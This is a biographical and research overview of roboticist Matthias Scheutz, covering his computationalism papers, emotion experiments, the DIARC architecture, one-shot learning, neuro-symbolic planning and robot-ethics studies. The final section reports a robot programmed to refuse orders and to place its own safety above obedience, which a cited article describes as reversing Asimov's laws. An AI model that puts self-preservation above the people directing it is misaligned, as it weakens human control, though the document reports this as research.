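# Matthias Scheutz: career from philosophy and cognitive science to the Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory at Tufts

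## How did Scheutz move from philosophy to robotics?

Matthias Scheutz earned his first doctorate in philosophy. He is now a computer scientist and cognitive scientist at Tufts University, where he directs the Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory. He builds robots that take spoken instructions and tries to make them follow human norms.

Several terms recur in his work. Human-robot interaction (HRI) is the study and design of how people and robots communicate and work together. A cognitive architecture is software that combines perception, language, memory, reasoning and action in one system, usually modelled on a theory of the mind. Computationalism is the view that mental processes are computations. A norm is a rule about what one ought or ought not to do in a given setting, such as keeping quiet in a library, and a community expects its members to follow it. Symbolic methods for choosing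 a robot's actions store its knowledge as explicit facts, rules and action scripts that a person can read and edit. A learned controller gets its behaviour from training on examples, and its knowledge is stored as many numbers that nobody can easily read.

### Degrees in Vienna and Indiana

The website The Conversation lists six degrees for Scheutz. He earned master's degrees in philosophy and formal logic and a doctorate in philosophy at the University of Vienna, and a master's in computer engineering at the Vienna University of Technology. At Indiana University he earned a master's in computer science and a joint doctorate in cognitive science and computer science. Tufts University dates the Vienna doctorate to 1995 and the Indiana doctorate to 1999. Because he had trained in Vienna as an engineer as well as a philosopher, his move to robotics was a smaller change than it would seem from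 his doctorates alone.

Neither of those profiles gives the title or supervisor of either dissertation, nor does his biography from the European Forum Alpbach, an Austrian conference. In 1995, the year of his Vienna doctorate, Scheutz published a 145-page book in German, *Ist das der Titel eines Buchs?* ("Is that the title of a book?"). Its subtitle describes it as a new analysis of self-reference, in which an expression refers to itself, as that title does. The book may have grown out of his Vienna dissertation, but its catalogue entry does not identify it as a dissertation.

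### When does a physical thing compute?

Scheutz's early papers are about implementation, the philosophical term for the relation between a program and the physical object that runs it. A program is an abstract set of states and transitions, so anyone who claims that the mind is a program run by the brain has to explain what it means for a physical object to run one.

He started from a problem that the philosopher Hilary Putnam had raised. Putnam claimed, as Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reports, that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and rules for passing between them. In a simplified form the argument runs:

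1. Assume that a system implements an automaton whenever someone can pair its physical states with the automaton's states so that they occur in the right order.
2. Take an automaton that alternates between two states, and run it for four minutes: A, B, A, B.
3. Watch a rock for the same four minutes. Heat, light and gravity act on it constantly, so it never returns to exactly the same physical state. Call its four successive states r1, r2, r3 and r4.
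4. Define A as "r1 or r3" and B as "r2 or r4".
5. The rock has now passed through A, B, A, B, and the laws of physics carried it from each state to the next. By step 1, it implements the automaton.

The same method also pairs the rock with whatever automaton a computationalist takes a mind to be. The philosopher Schweizer adds buckets of water and microwave ovens, which would then have the same cognitive attributes as people.

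Scheutz blamed step 1. In *When Physical Systems Realize Functions* (1999), he argued that no account that matches states to states can escape Putnam's result while keeping the standard notions of computation. He proposed dropping "computation" and "implementation" and asking instead when a system realizes a function. Roughly, a system does so if the way it turns inputs into outputs, as described by physics, corresponds to the function's arguments and values. He then added practical constraints until he reached what he called digital systems, physical systems that people could actually use and possibly build. These exclude a rock, because it has no inputs that people can set or outputs that they can read.

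Two years later, in *Causal vs. Computational Complexity?* (2001), he based implementation on bisimulation, a notion from computer science. Two systems are bisimilar if each can match every step the other takes. For example, one lamp might have a button and two internal states, on and off, while a second lamp has a button that moves a wheel through four positions, with the light on at the first and third. The lamps respond to each press in the same way, but their internal states can't be paired one-to-one. On Scheutz's definition, both lamps implement the same computation even though the second has more internal states, so a system's causal complexity can differ from its computational complexity. He thought this left computationalism unharmed, but he was less sure about functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role.

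The main rival answer keeps the matching of states but makes it stricter. In *On implementing a computation* (1994), Chalmers had required the causal structure of the system to mirror the formal structure of the computation. This match must cover what the system would have done from other states and under other inputs, but the rock's pairing covers only the four states it passed through. Chalmers also worked with automata whose states have several parts, which makes accidental matches much less likely. If Chalmers is right, Scheutz rejected a view that only needed repair. The two accounts also disagree about the lamps, which matters for minds because anyone who thinks that a mind depends on fine causal detail will not want a definition under which the four-position wheel makes no difference.

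Jerry DeJohn and Eric Dietrich, two philosophers at Binghamton University, objected in *Subvert the Dominant Paradigm!* that cognitive scientists begin with a system's behaviour and look for the computation that explains it, rather than picking a computation and looking for something that implements it. Their target was Chalmers, but the objection applies to Scheutz's papers too. It seems right as a description of scientific practice, but it doesn't solve the problem of the rock, because an interpretation explains very little if every interpretation fits. Giunti (2017), in *What is a physical realization*, called Putnam's argument clearly flawed but still thought it showed the need for a precise account of realization.

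DeJohn and Dietrich were reviewing a book that Scheutz had edited, *Computationalism: New Directions* (2002). It answered critics who said that computationalism defines computation in purely abstract terms and so neglects bodies and real time. In a passage quoted in the University of York's review, *Computationalism* (2011), the preface suggests that the fault may lie with the current understanding of computing. It calls for a successor notion that takes computing to be "concrete, semantic, embodied, interactive, and intentional". (Intentional here means being about something, as a map is about a place.)

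The contributors disagreed. Jack Copeland argued that Alan Turing's abstract machine captures what a human clerk can do with pencil and paper, and that other mechanisms might do more. Aaron Sloman argued that Turing machines are irrelevant to AI, because a machine that controls a body has to deal with a changing world. DeJohn and Dietrich were scornful of much of this. They saw computationalism as only the claim that cognition is the execution of functions a Turing machine can compute, which leaves the choice of hardware open. But they agreed with Sloman that everyday AI work doesn't need Turing machines.

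### Hungry agents at Notre Dame

Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, had also supervised Scheutz as a postdoctoral researcher. By June 2001 the two had finished a paper that listed Scheutz's new affiliation, the computer science department at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana. He directed the Artificial Intelligence and Robotics Laboratory there, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's undated biography. He had moved from asking what makes something a computation to building small artificial creatures and seeing which designs survived. "Ultimately, I want to understand what it takes to build a mind," he said in Tufts Now's *What Would R2-D2 Do?* (2012).

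*Affect and Agent Control* (2001) examines whether affect (emotion-like states) benefits a simple agent. It defines affect by function to avoid the question of whether a program can feel. A belief-like state tends to change to fit the world, while a desire-like state makes the agent change the world to fit the state. Affective states are desire-like, so a "hunger" signal that uses a reading of the agent's energy level to steer it towards food is affective, but the reading alone is not.

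The test was a simulated field, usually 800 units square, where fixed and moving hazards killed agents on contact. Food appeared at random spots and vanished after a set time if no agent ate it. Agents burned energy constantly, died if they ran out or bumped into each other, and produced offspring once mature. A reactive agent steered by a weighted sum, *a*·*S* + *b*·*F*, where *S* and *F* summarise the direction and nearness of hazards and food respectively, and *a* and *b* are fixed weights. An affective agent was identical except that its energy level altered *b*. When it was full, it tended to avoid food and the agents crowded around it.

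Scheutz and Sloman ran each setting ten times for 10,000 updates. They started with five agents of one kind, or with five of each kind together, and measured the average number alive.

| Hazards (fixed + moving) | Reactive, alone | Affective, alone | Reactive, mixed | Affective, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 0 | 14.6 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| 10 + 10 | 11.9 | 17.2 | 1.6 | 14.5 |
| 30 + 30 | 7.5 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 15.1 |
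| 50 + 50 | 0.2 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

This large advantage depended on the rules. Without reproduction, the reactive agents almost always did slightly better. Hunger helped because it spread the agents out, so the young did not immediately have to fight their neighbours for food. Scarcer food also reduced the advantage, since waiting to get hungry is a poor strategy when food is hard to find.

They then started the link between energy and food-seeking at a random value and let it mutate. A working hunger evolved in five of ten runs without hazards and in two of ten with 30 hazards of each kind. No affective agents survived in the two most crowded settings, because there was no room for trial and error.

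By 2004 he had made this into a general method. In *How to Determine the Utility of Emotions*, Scheutz (2004) complained that most emotional agents in AI merely displayed emotion, and that designers applied familiar labels too freely. A state triggered by loud noises, for example, is closer to "startle" than to "surprise". He proposed defining an emotion by what it requires of the architecture, building agents with and without it, testing both kinds across many settings, and comparing their performance relative to the computation they used. An emotional agent may perform no better than a planner but need far less computation, as he reported for several foraging and survival tasks. His worked example gave weaker evidence. Agents with a simple "anger", which made them readier to fight after repeated collisions, survived in greater numbers at their best setting, but the difference (p < 0.09)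 missed the usual 0.05 threshold. He still concluded that anger was useful in such environments.

### A robot with a frightened voice

Scheutz next worked with a real robot among people. In *Toward Affective Cognitive Robots for Human-Robot Interaction* (2006), he, Paul Schermerhorn and colleagues described a wheeled robot that worked as a waiter. It found a person in a room, chatted, took a drink order, drove to the bar and came back with the glass. The robot followed a written script, and a "happiness" value, which rose when things went well, affected how long it talked. The team reported that their software for reading emotion in faces was too unreliable for practical use, and that the robot was too brittle for a full quantitative test.

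In *The Utility of Affect Expression in Natural Language Interactions*, Scheutz, Schermerhorn and Kramer (2006) tested whether a robot that expresses affect helps a human-robot team do its job. The robot ran an early version of DIARC, the cognitive architecture Scheutz has developed ever since. The robot ranked its goals by priority, *P* = *U* · *I*. Urgency *U* is the fraction of the allotted time that has passed, so a goal with one minute left out of three has an urgency of two thirds. Importance is *I* = *B*·*A*ₚ − *C*·*A*ₙ, where *B* is the benefit of reaching the goal, *C* is the cost, and *A*ₚ and *A*ₙ are the robot's positive and negative moods. Successes such as a correctly parsed sentence raised the positive mood, and failures raised the negative one.

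The story was a space mission. In a room of about five by six metres, a person steered the robot by voice to find a spot with a signal strong enough to transmit data. The robot's map held six local peaks, and only two were strong enough. After a minute the robot announced that its battery was low, a minute later that one minute remained, and at three minutes that the battery had died and the task had failed. The authors compared three conditions:

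- In the control condition the robot's voice stayed neutral.
- In the "self" condition the voice grew more frightened from the first battery warning on, in step with the urgency of the robot's own goal.
- In the "other" condition the voice changed only when the software heard stress in the person's voice.

The participants were 24 male students of computer science and engineering. The warnings raised their average self-rated stress from 3.70 to 5.67. The three groups did not differ significantly on the main measure, time to finish (p = 0.106). The researchers then pooled the two affective groups and found a significant difference from the controls (p = 0.038). When they measured success or failure instead of time, they found a difference among all three groups (p < 0.01). They concluded that affect expressed at the right time can improve a team's performance.

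The result is promising, but the sample was very small, and Scheutz and colleagues had to analyze the data a second and third time to get it. They also recruited three more people and moved some from the "other" group to the controls because they had finished before the robot's voice changed. This breaks the random assignment, although adding successful finishers to the controls should, if anything, have hidden an effect. The paper gives no average times for the groups, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge.

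Later work complicated this account. Donahue and Scheutz (2015), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Affect and Embodiment on Attention*, reexamined video and audio from earlier team studies and found complex relationships between the robot's voice, its physical presence, and what people said and attended to. A 2019 critique, *Emotion Expression in HRI*, reviewed papers on robot emotion from the field's main conference since 2006. It objected that mainstream research treats displays of emotion as readouts of an inner state, when people show emotion largely because the situation calls for it. The "self" condition relied on such a readout, though a dying battery is also a situation in which people would expect some alarm.

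### Indiana again

Scheutz returned to Indiana University before he moved to Tufts, but there are few records of those years. Neurotree, an academic genealogy site, lists two of his graduate students at the Bloomington campus, Jack Jeremy Harris from 2008 to 2011 and Richard Veale from 2008 to 2014. Grantome, a database of research funding, lists a $74,999 grant to Indiana University in September 2007. It funded a study of whether a robot that changes its voice in response to human stress improves a team's performance, the same question as in 2006. The entry lists no investigator, so it suggests but does not prove that Scheutz had arrived by then.

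None of these sources gives his rank at Indiana or the dates of his appointment. The European Forum Alpbach biography, written after he became a professor at Tufts, still lists him as an adjunct professor in Indiana's School of Informatics and Computing.

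## What has he built at Tufts, and what posts does he hold now?

Scheutz came to Tufts to develop its cognitive science programme, according to Tufts Now's *My Robot, My Friend?*, which gives no date for the move. When Tufts Now profiled him in 2012, he was an associate professor of computer science and also had an appointment in the psychology department.

It is unclear whether he founded the Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory at Tufts or brought it with him from Indiana, and the lab's *Our Team* page gives no founding date. DIARC, the software at the centre of the lab's work, is older than his time at Tufts. *Novel Mechanisms for Natural Human-Robot Interactions in the DIARC* recounts that his group introduced it while preparing for a 2005 robot competition run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The group planned its waiter robot for an event there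 that required robots to interact freely with people.

### From a sentence to an action

DIARC (Distributed Integrated Affect Reflection Cognition) is a set of programs that run side by side, each with its own job, such as recognising speech, finding objects in a camera image or moving an arm. It grew out of ADE, earlier software from Scheutz's group that let such programs run together and exchange messages. Evan Krause, then the lab's assistant director and now its manager, told Tufts Now in 2012 that a robot's components need "some sort of common currency" to work together.

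Suppose a person says "Pick up the knife by the handle" to a robot that knows all of those words. Scheutz, Krause and colleagues (2017), in *Spoken Instruction-Based One-Shot Object and Action Learning in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture*, describe the components that handle such a sentence:

1. The speech recogniser turns the sound into text.
2. The parser turns the text into a logical expression, pickUp(self, partOf(handle, knife)). It uses a dictionary that gives each word a grammatical type and a meaning.
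3. The dialogue component works out what kind of utterance this is. Here it is a literal command, so the robot replies "OK".
4. The reasoning component turns the command into a goal and sends it to the action manager.
5. The action manager retrieves the stored script for picking things up. The script needs a place to grip, so the action manager requests a grasp point on the handle from the vision component.
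6. The vision component builds a search out of smaller modules. One finds knives, and another looks for the handle only within the knives it has found. The result is a graph of objects, their parts and possible grasps, and each label has a confidence between 0 and 1.
7. The manipulation component selects a grasp that fits the request, closes the gripper and lifts the knife.

If a step fails, the action manager reports the failure to the dialogue component, and the robot can ask for help.

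Many requests are less direct. *Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture* (2016) works through "Can you bring me something to cut a tomato?", which is phrased as a question and names no tool. DIARC turns it into the goal possess(human, cutwith(tomato)) and expands it into a script: find, pick up and bring. To find a suitable tool, the robot uses rules that link an object's appearance and setting to what people can do with it. Each rule has an uncertainty interval, such as [0.8, 1]. Some rules are social, so the robot can consider norms when choosing an object.

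A single trained network would turn the camera image and the words into movements without a separate script. A robot that runs DIARC can inspect its own scripts. *Can you do this?* (2020) uses this ability for self-assessment by adding probabilities to the scripts, so that a robot can answer questions about its performance before, during and after a mission.

DIARC contains neural networks, including a small one in the 2017 version that scored possible hand positions for a grasp. But engineers have to supply the basic actions and detectors, and if no module can satisfy some part of a visual search, the search fails.

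### Learning from one instruction

The lab's best-known work deals with that kind of failure by letting people teach the robot as they talk to it. In a video from around 2012, the robot Cindy, a tall metal frame with motorised arms on a two-wheeled base, had to find a first-aid kit but said it did not know what one looked like. A graduate student described a white box with a red cross on it, and Cindy spotted the box and picked it up by the handle. Two years later, Krause, Zillich and colleagues presented a method for recognising an object immediately after hearing one description of it, and demonstrated it on a robot.

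In the 2017 paper, a person told the robot to pick up a knife by the handle, but the robot didn't even know the word "handle". The speech recogniser compared the sound with its stored words, found nothing similar enough and saved it as UT1, for "unknown token 1". The parser treated UT1 as a noun because it came after "the". The robot said "OK" and started looking for the UT1 part of the knife, but the search failed.

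It then asked what a handle was. It had no spelling or pronunciation for "handle", so it played back its recording of the person saying the word. The person answered that the orange part of the knife was the handle. DIARC stored this as looksLike(UT1, partOf(orange, knife)), which uses only things the vision component could already find. When the person repeated the command, the robot picked up the knife by its handle.

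In the paper's other demonstration, a person taught a different robot to squat by telling it to raise its hands, crouch, stand up, and then lower its hands. The action manager recorded these commands as a new script, and the robot could then squat on request. Scheutz and colleagues won the best paper award at that year's International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems.

Scheutz and colleagues offered as evidence two uncut videos and a grammar of the instructions that the system could handle. They reported a success rate of nearly 100% on repeated commands but did not give the number of trials. They argued that a random sample of definitions would prove nothing, just as multiplying a few numbers does not make a correct multiplication algorithm any more correct. This argument is fair for how the system links words to meanings but weak for hearing, seeing and gripping, where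 real robots often fail. They conceded that a learned skill is only as robust as the parts it relies on.

They also acknowledged that a single lesson can't teach a general concept. The robot had learned that the orange part of this knife was its handle, which would not help it find the handle of a white mug.

Changing a skill raises a different problem from adding one. Scheutz's example, in Tufts University's *The Human-Robot Connection*, is a robot that can make pancakes and is told to replace regular milk with soy milk. Suppose its script is to get flour, get milk, mix them in a bowl and fry the batter. The robot has to replace "milk" in this script only. If it changed what "milk" means everywhere, it would start putting soy milk in people's coffee. If it rewrote the general action of mixing, it could spoil other recipes. And if only one guest wants soy milk, the robot has to return to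 the old recipe afterwards.

Scheutz said that his group had developed methods for making such changes temporarily or permanently, so that the robot can do the new task at once without forgetting older skills. These methods depend on a script that has milk as a separate item, which the robot can find and replace. He and his colleagues pointed out in 2017 that new information can alter what a neural network has already learned. A learned controller that takes instructions in words might still replace the milk without more training, but nobody could read its recipe beforehand to check it.

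### Degrees, a company and a robot in a pub

Tufts started a doctoral programme in human-robot interaction in autumn 2017 and planned to add a master's in September 2018. Tufts Now called the graduate programme the first in the United States. Its core courses cover human-robot interaction, robot design and control, robot programming, modelling for engineering systems, and ethics. The programme was still small in 2022–23, when it had 18 master's students and seven doctoral students and awarded eight master's degrees and one doctorate, according to the Tufts School of Engineering's *Annual Report 2023* (2023).

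Scheutz also runs a company, Thinking Robots. In *Learning Tasks and Missions from Natural Language Instructions in One Shot*, a summary of the company's technology, he said that its software lets machines learn about objects, actions, rules and goals through dialogue, without large datasets or expensive training. The product uses the same approach as the 2017 paper.

The company and the lab developed a delivery robot for the Tufts Pop-Up Pub, in the university's Hotung Café. Guests ordered at the bar, and dining staff could tell the robot which table to take the food to. According to Tufts School of Engineering's *Robot serves orders in the Tufts Pop-Up Pub*, the robot used symbolic methods and needed neither Wi-Fi nor cloud services. It had escorted patients at the Tufts dental school and collected data on their experience. The lab planned to demonstrate another robot running the same software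 at Tufts Medical Center.

The pub trial ran in the 2024–25 academic year, and the developers limited the robot to simple interactions and deliveries. The trial showed that the software could run outside the lab, but the school's article gives no figures for completed orders or mistakes that would show how well it worked. The general manager of retail dining valued the robot mainly as a novelty that might draw people in.

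### Symbolic planning against learned control

The main alternative to Scheutz's approach is now the vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. His lab has studied how to combine the two. In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) searched a VLA called OpenVLA for internal representations of objects, their relations and the state of an action, which a cognitive architecture could use. They described VLAs as unreliable black boxes that are sensitive to changes in their surroundings, but acknowledged that cognitive architectures suffer from "rigid predefined execution".

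In *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting*, Lorang, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a system that combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. It learns both the symbols and the movements from a few demonstrations. In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) tested this neuro-symbolic method against π0, an openly available VLA from the company Physical Intelligence.

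The task was the Towers of Hanoi, played with blocks by a simulated robot arm. The robot had to move a tower from the left platform to the right one, one block at a time, and could never put a larger block on a smaller one. Duggan and colleagues compared three systems:

- The end-to-end VLA received only the command "Play Towers of Hanoi". They had trained it further on 300 demonstrations, half of them full three-block games.
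- The planner-guided VLA had the same demonstrations but received the correct next step in words, such as which block to pick up.
- The neuro-symbolic system trained on 50 demonstrations of stacking and never saw a full game. It inferred a set of symbolic rules from them, and a conventional planner used the rules to work out the moves. Neural networks located the blocks and controlled the arm.

| | End-to-end VLA | Planner-guided VLA | Neuro-symbolic |
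|---|---|---|---|
| Success, single move | 87.0% | 59.6% | 99.0% |
| Success, three blocks | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Success, four blocks (new to all) | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Training time | 40 h 26 min | 39 h 42 min | 34 min |
| Training energy (megajoules) | 68.5 | 64.9 | 0.85 |
| Energy per three-block attempt (kilojoules) | 7.96 | 6.94 | 0.83 |

Much of the gap on three blocks seems to come from errors in carrying out moves rather than in planning them. Three blocks take at least seven moves (2³ − 1). If each move independently had an 87% chance of success, the end-to-end VLA's single-move rate, the VLA would finish about 38% of its games (0.87⁷), close to the 34% it achieved. The same calculation for the neuro-symbolic system gives 93%, against an actual 95%. Duggan and colleagues also blamed mainly low-level errors, such as repeatedly failing to reach the right position for a grasp.

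The four-block game is better evidence that the VLAs did not generalise. Both seemed to repeat the opening move of the three-block game, putting the top block on the right platform, but with four blocks it has to go on the middle one. The planner-guided VLA did this even though its instructions were correct.

The neuro-symbolic system, however, did not have to discover all of the puzzle's structure from images and movements, because its demonstrations came with labels that people had assigned and with information about which transitions between states were possible. The VLAs did not get this information. Duggan and colleagues also kept a default setting in π0's training software that was meant for a different kind of data, though they reported that switching it off did not change the overall pattern. They ran the whole test in simulation, with one VLA and one puzzle whose fixed rules suit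 a planner. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, welcomed the result as support for an approach he has long favoured, but noted that the system was purpose-built rather than general.

The university's publicity claimed more than the paper supports. Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance* said the neuro-symbolic system used 1% of a VLA's energy in training and 5% in operation. The training figure is about right. For operation, the paper's measurements give 8% to 12% on single moves and three-block games, and 25% to 29% on four-block games, where the failing VLAs stopped early. The saving is larger per completed three-block game, at about 0.9 kilojoules against 23 for the end-to-end VLA. The same article suggested that current language models and VLAs may be the wrong foundation for reliable, energy-efficient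 AI, but one simulated puzzle is far too little evidence for that.

Further training can also greatly improve learned control. *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026) used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to improve a VLA on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks. The success rate on the long tasks rose from 17.3% to 97.6%. On six manipulation tasks from another benchmark, RoboTwin 2.0, the average success rate rose from 31.9% to 90.0%.

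*Spiking World-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes a way to save energy without symbols, using a learned controller whose units are active only some of the time. In simulation, the controller achieved competitive success rates with far less energy than conventional networks. It also worked on a real robot arm.

None of these results comes from the Towers of Hanoi, so they don't overturn the lab's finding. Other groups have also found long procedures difficult for VLAs. In *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation*, Chavan, Shi and colleagues (2026) called the models brittle on long procedures and gave them explicit graphs of the steps. *NS-VLA* (2026) reports that adding a symbolic plan raised the success rate on a real robot arm from 40% to 60%, with 100 trials of each version.

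The main practical choice is how much of a robot's knowledge to keep explicit. Explicit plans seem most useful for tasks with fixed rules, such as industrial assembly, where Duggan and colleagues also expect them to help. Some of Scheutz's current doctoral students work on combining symbolic and learned methods. Helen Lu, for example, adds generative AI to the robots' symbolic architecture so that they can help people with creative tasks.

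### Professorship and fellowships

Scheutz was a full professor by 2018. In 2022, Tufts trustee Steven Karol and his wife, Michelle, established the Karol Family Applied Technology Professorship, according to the Tufts School of Engineering's *Named Professorships*. Karol had toured the lab and watched a robot follow spoken commands, then immediately pass its new skills to a second robot. Scheutz became the first holder of the professorship in the 2022–23 academic year. AAAI elected him a fellow that year, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science did so in 2024–25, the School of Engineering reported.

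As of late 2026 he holds the Karol professorship in the Department of Computer Science and directs the Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory and the master's and doctoral programmes in human-robot interaction. The Robotics Summit, an industry conference, lists him as president and CEO of Thinking Robots.

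## Who has funded and shared his research, and what did it find?

Over fifteen years, Scheutz has been principal or co-principal investigator on government and industry grants worth more than $30 million, according to his speaker biography for the Robotics Summit. That total includes grants he shared with other investigators, so it reflects the size of his collaborations more than his own lab's budget.

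His funders include the Office of Naval Research (ONR), which pays for science of interest to the US Navy, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency. The World Science Festival's undated biography, *Matthias Scheutz*, also lists him as a programme manager of the Center for Applied Brain and Cognitive Sciences, a joint venture with the US Army's soldier research centre at Natick. The biography describes the joint venture as new and gives no dates for his role.

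### A project on moral competence

His best-documented grant is for a project called Moral Competence in Computational Architectures for Robots. The US Department of Defense awarded it in 2014 through the Office of Naval Research (ONR), under its Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI), which funds teams from several universities. Scheutz led the team, whose members came from Tufts, Brown, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, Georgetown and Yale, according to Tufts.

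Scheutz described moral competence as, roughly, the ability to learn, reason with, act on and talk about the laws and conventions on which people tend to agree, in Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Rensselaer Professors Part of Team Funded To Teach Robots Right From Wrong* (2014). By this definition, a robot needs to know what its community expects, but its builders don't have to decide which moral theory is true.

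Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown, studied moral competence in people. He told Kevin Stacey, in an interview for Brown, that a morally competent person knows the local norms, acts on them, notices when others break them, and has the words to justify or apologise for a breach. His lab was collecting moral vocabulary from thesauruses and everyday conversation, and turning its theory of blame into a form a computer could run. Once the engineers had a prototype, he planned to test it on people, for example by asking whether they would put a loved one in its care.

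Selmer Bringsjord, who headed Rensselaer's cognitive science department, worked on the logic. In his design, every decision would go through a very fast ethical check. If the check found a problem, the robot would start slower reasoning in a richer logic. His example was a robot medic that is carrying urgently needed medicine to a field hospital when it meets a Marine with a broken thigh bone. The robot has to decide whether to stop. If it stops and only traction can prevent fatal bleeding, it also has to decide whether it may cause him the extreme pain of traction. Bringsjord argued that no finite set of rules written in advance could cover every situation in a war. In a simpler example from the RAIR Lab, his group at Rensselaer, a robot that has to help all injured soldiers finds two of them but has only one health pack. It should not freeze and help neither soldier.

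The team promised robots that would understand questions about ethics in English and produce proofs and arguments to justify their decisions. It would build the whole system on DIARC and release much of the software as open source. The project would end with "rigorous, demanding demonstrations" of robots acting ethically while conditions changed and values competed.

### Blaming a robot for doing nothing

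In an early study, *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) asked whether people hold a robot and a human to the same standard. The paper won a best paper award at the field's main conference. Participants read a version of the trolley problem, a standard dilemma in moral philosophy. A train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and will hit a wall. Either a repairman or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one miner. Participants judged whether switching was permissible. They also learned what the repairman or robot had decided, and rated how much blame he or it deserved.

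In two online experiments with 316 people in total, participants expected the robot more strongly than the human to sacrifice the one miner, and blamed the robot more than the human for not doing so. They generally thought the human was allowed to switch the train, but blamed him more for switching it than for doing nothing.

Later studies support only part of this. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) reanalysed the first of the two experiments, in which 73.5% of participants called the switch permissible for the robot and 65.4% for the human. With 127 people, that gap could easily be chance (p = 0.36). Scheutz and Malle had meanwhile run a series of US studies with over 3,000 participants. In their replications of the 2015 test, people applied indistinguishable norms to robots and humans but still blamed the robot more for not acting.

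Komatsu and colleagues also ran the test in Japan, first using the switch story with 503 Japanese participants. Their second experiment compared Japanese and American participants on a harsher story, in which the agent can stop the train by opening a chute and dropping coal on the track, but a miner falls through with the coal and dies. The table shows average blame, with higher numbers meaning more blame.

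| Story and decision | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Switch (Japan), agent acts | 38.3 | 36.3 |
| Switch (Japan), agent holds back | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| Chute (Japan and US), agent acts | 41.2 | 42.4 |
| Chute (Japan and US), agent holds back | 14.3 | 23.7 |

These averages exclude participants who said that a robot can't be a target of moral judgment or who shifted the blame to its designers. They made up 16% of those who read about a robot in the first experiment, and about a third in earlier US studies.

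In both stories, participants blamed the robot more than the human for holding back, and about the same for acting. The difference for holding back was modest. In the chute story it was 0.36 standard deviations, and it was not statistically significant among the Americans alone. Participants also blamed the robot more for acting than for holding back, as they did the human. These results don't show the full reversal the team had described earlier, in which robots were blamed more for holding back than for acting.

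The effect also depends on what people imagine. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, by Malle, Scheutz and two colleagues, added drawings to the story and found the difference only for a mechanical-looking robot, not a humanoid one. Their lab had also found that the difference could disappear if the text drew attention to the victim, for instance by saying that the agent would "direct the train toward the single miner". *AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, reported three studies that used a national security dilemma instead of the train story. It again found that people applied the same norms to artificial agents and humans but assigned them different amounts of blame.

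Other groups' results are mixed. *Machines and humans in sacrificial moral dilemmas* (2023) found similar norms for humans and robots in the trolley case. In the footbridge case, where someone has to push a person off a bridge to stop the train, more participants thought a robot should act than thought a human should. An experiment described in PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* conflicted with the 2015 result. Participants found an AI's decision to act in the trolley case less permissible than a human's and blamed the AI more.

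People do not always want a robot to save the larger number of people. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, that removed the option of doing nothing. Participants judged a robot more favourably when it rescued one innocent victim of an accident than when it rescued two people who had caused the accident.

So the 2015 study is weak support for building robots that sacrifice one person to save several. Its more durable finding is that people blame a robot somewhat more than a human for failing to act, even when they think the same action is right for both. This matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want, because much of that work uses what a human would do in the same situation as its benchmark. Chen and Xie (2026) point out in *The Alignment Target Problem* that studies of this kind challenge that benchmark,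 and they add people's judgments of a system's designers to the comparison.

### Refusing an order

A robot that follows norms will sometimes have to refuse an instruction. Most robots that could refuse at all did so only because they didn't know how to do something or weren't able to. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, listed five conditions that a robot should check before it agrees:

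1. Knowledge: does it know how to do this?
2. Capacity: is it physically able to?
3. Goal priority and timing: can it do this right now?
4. Social role and obligation: does its role oblige it to do this for this person?
5. Normative permissibility: would doing this break any norm?

Gordon Briggs, who worked in Scheutz's lab, and Scheutz wrote the last two conditions into DIARC as a rule:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

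The robot adopts an action as a goal if it has an obligation to do it and does not have permission to leave it undone. Obligations come from roles. A supervisor can give ordinary orders, but only an administrator can give certain reserved ones. The robot has permission to refuse an action that might harm anyone, including itself.

They demonstrated this on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, standing near an edge. It sat down and stood up when a person told it to. When told to walk forward, it started, but its sonar found nothing ahead to stand on, so it stopped and gave that as its reason. The person repeated the order. The robot had now stored the fact that there was a drop, so the safety rule blocked the goal before it moved, and it replied that walking was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it. The robot treated this as an exception to the rule and walked forward at the next order.

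Other videos showed it refusing to walk into an obstacle and refusing someone who lacked the authority to give the order.

None of the published rules would have helped the robot judge whether to believe the promise. A person who wanted to break the robot could have made the same promise and then stepped back. The demonstration also used only one ethical principle, avoiding harm, and the programmers had written the lookup for explanations by hand. Briggs and Scheutz called it a proof of concept and planned to test it on people.

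IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* pointed out that the robot put self-preservation before obeying humans, reversing the order in science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The article did not present this as a problem, because nobody could run computers that obeyed everyone without question.

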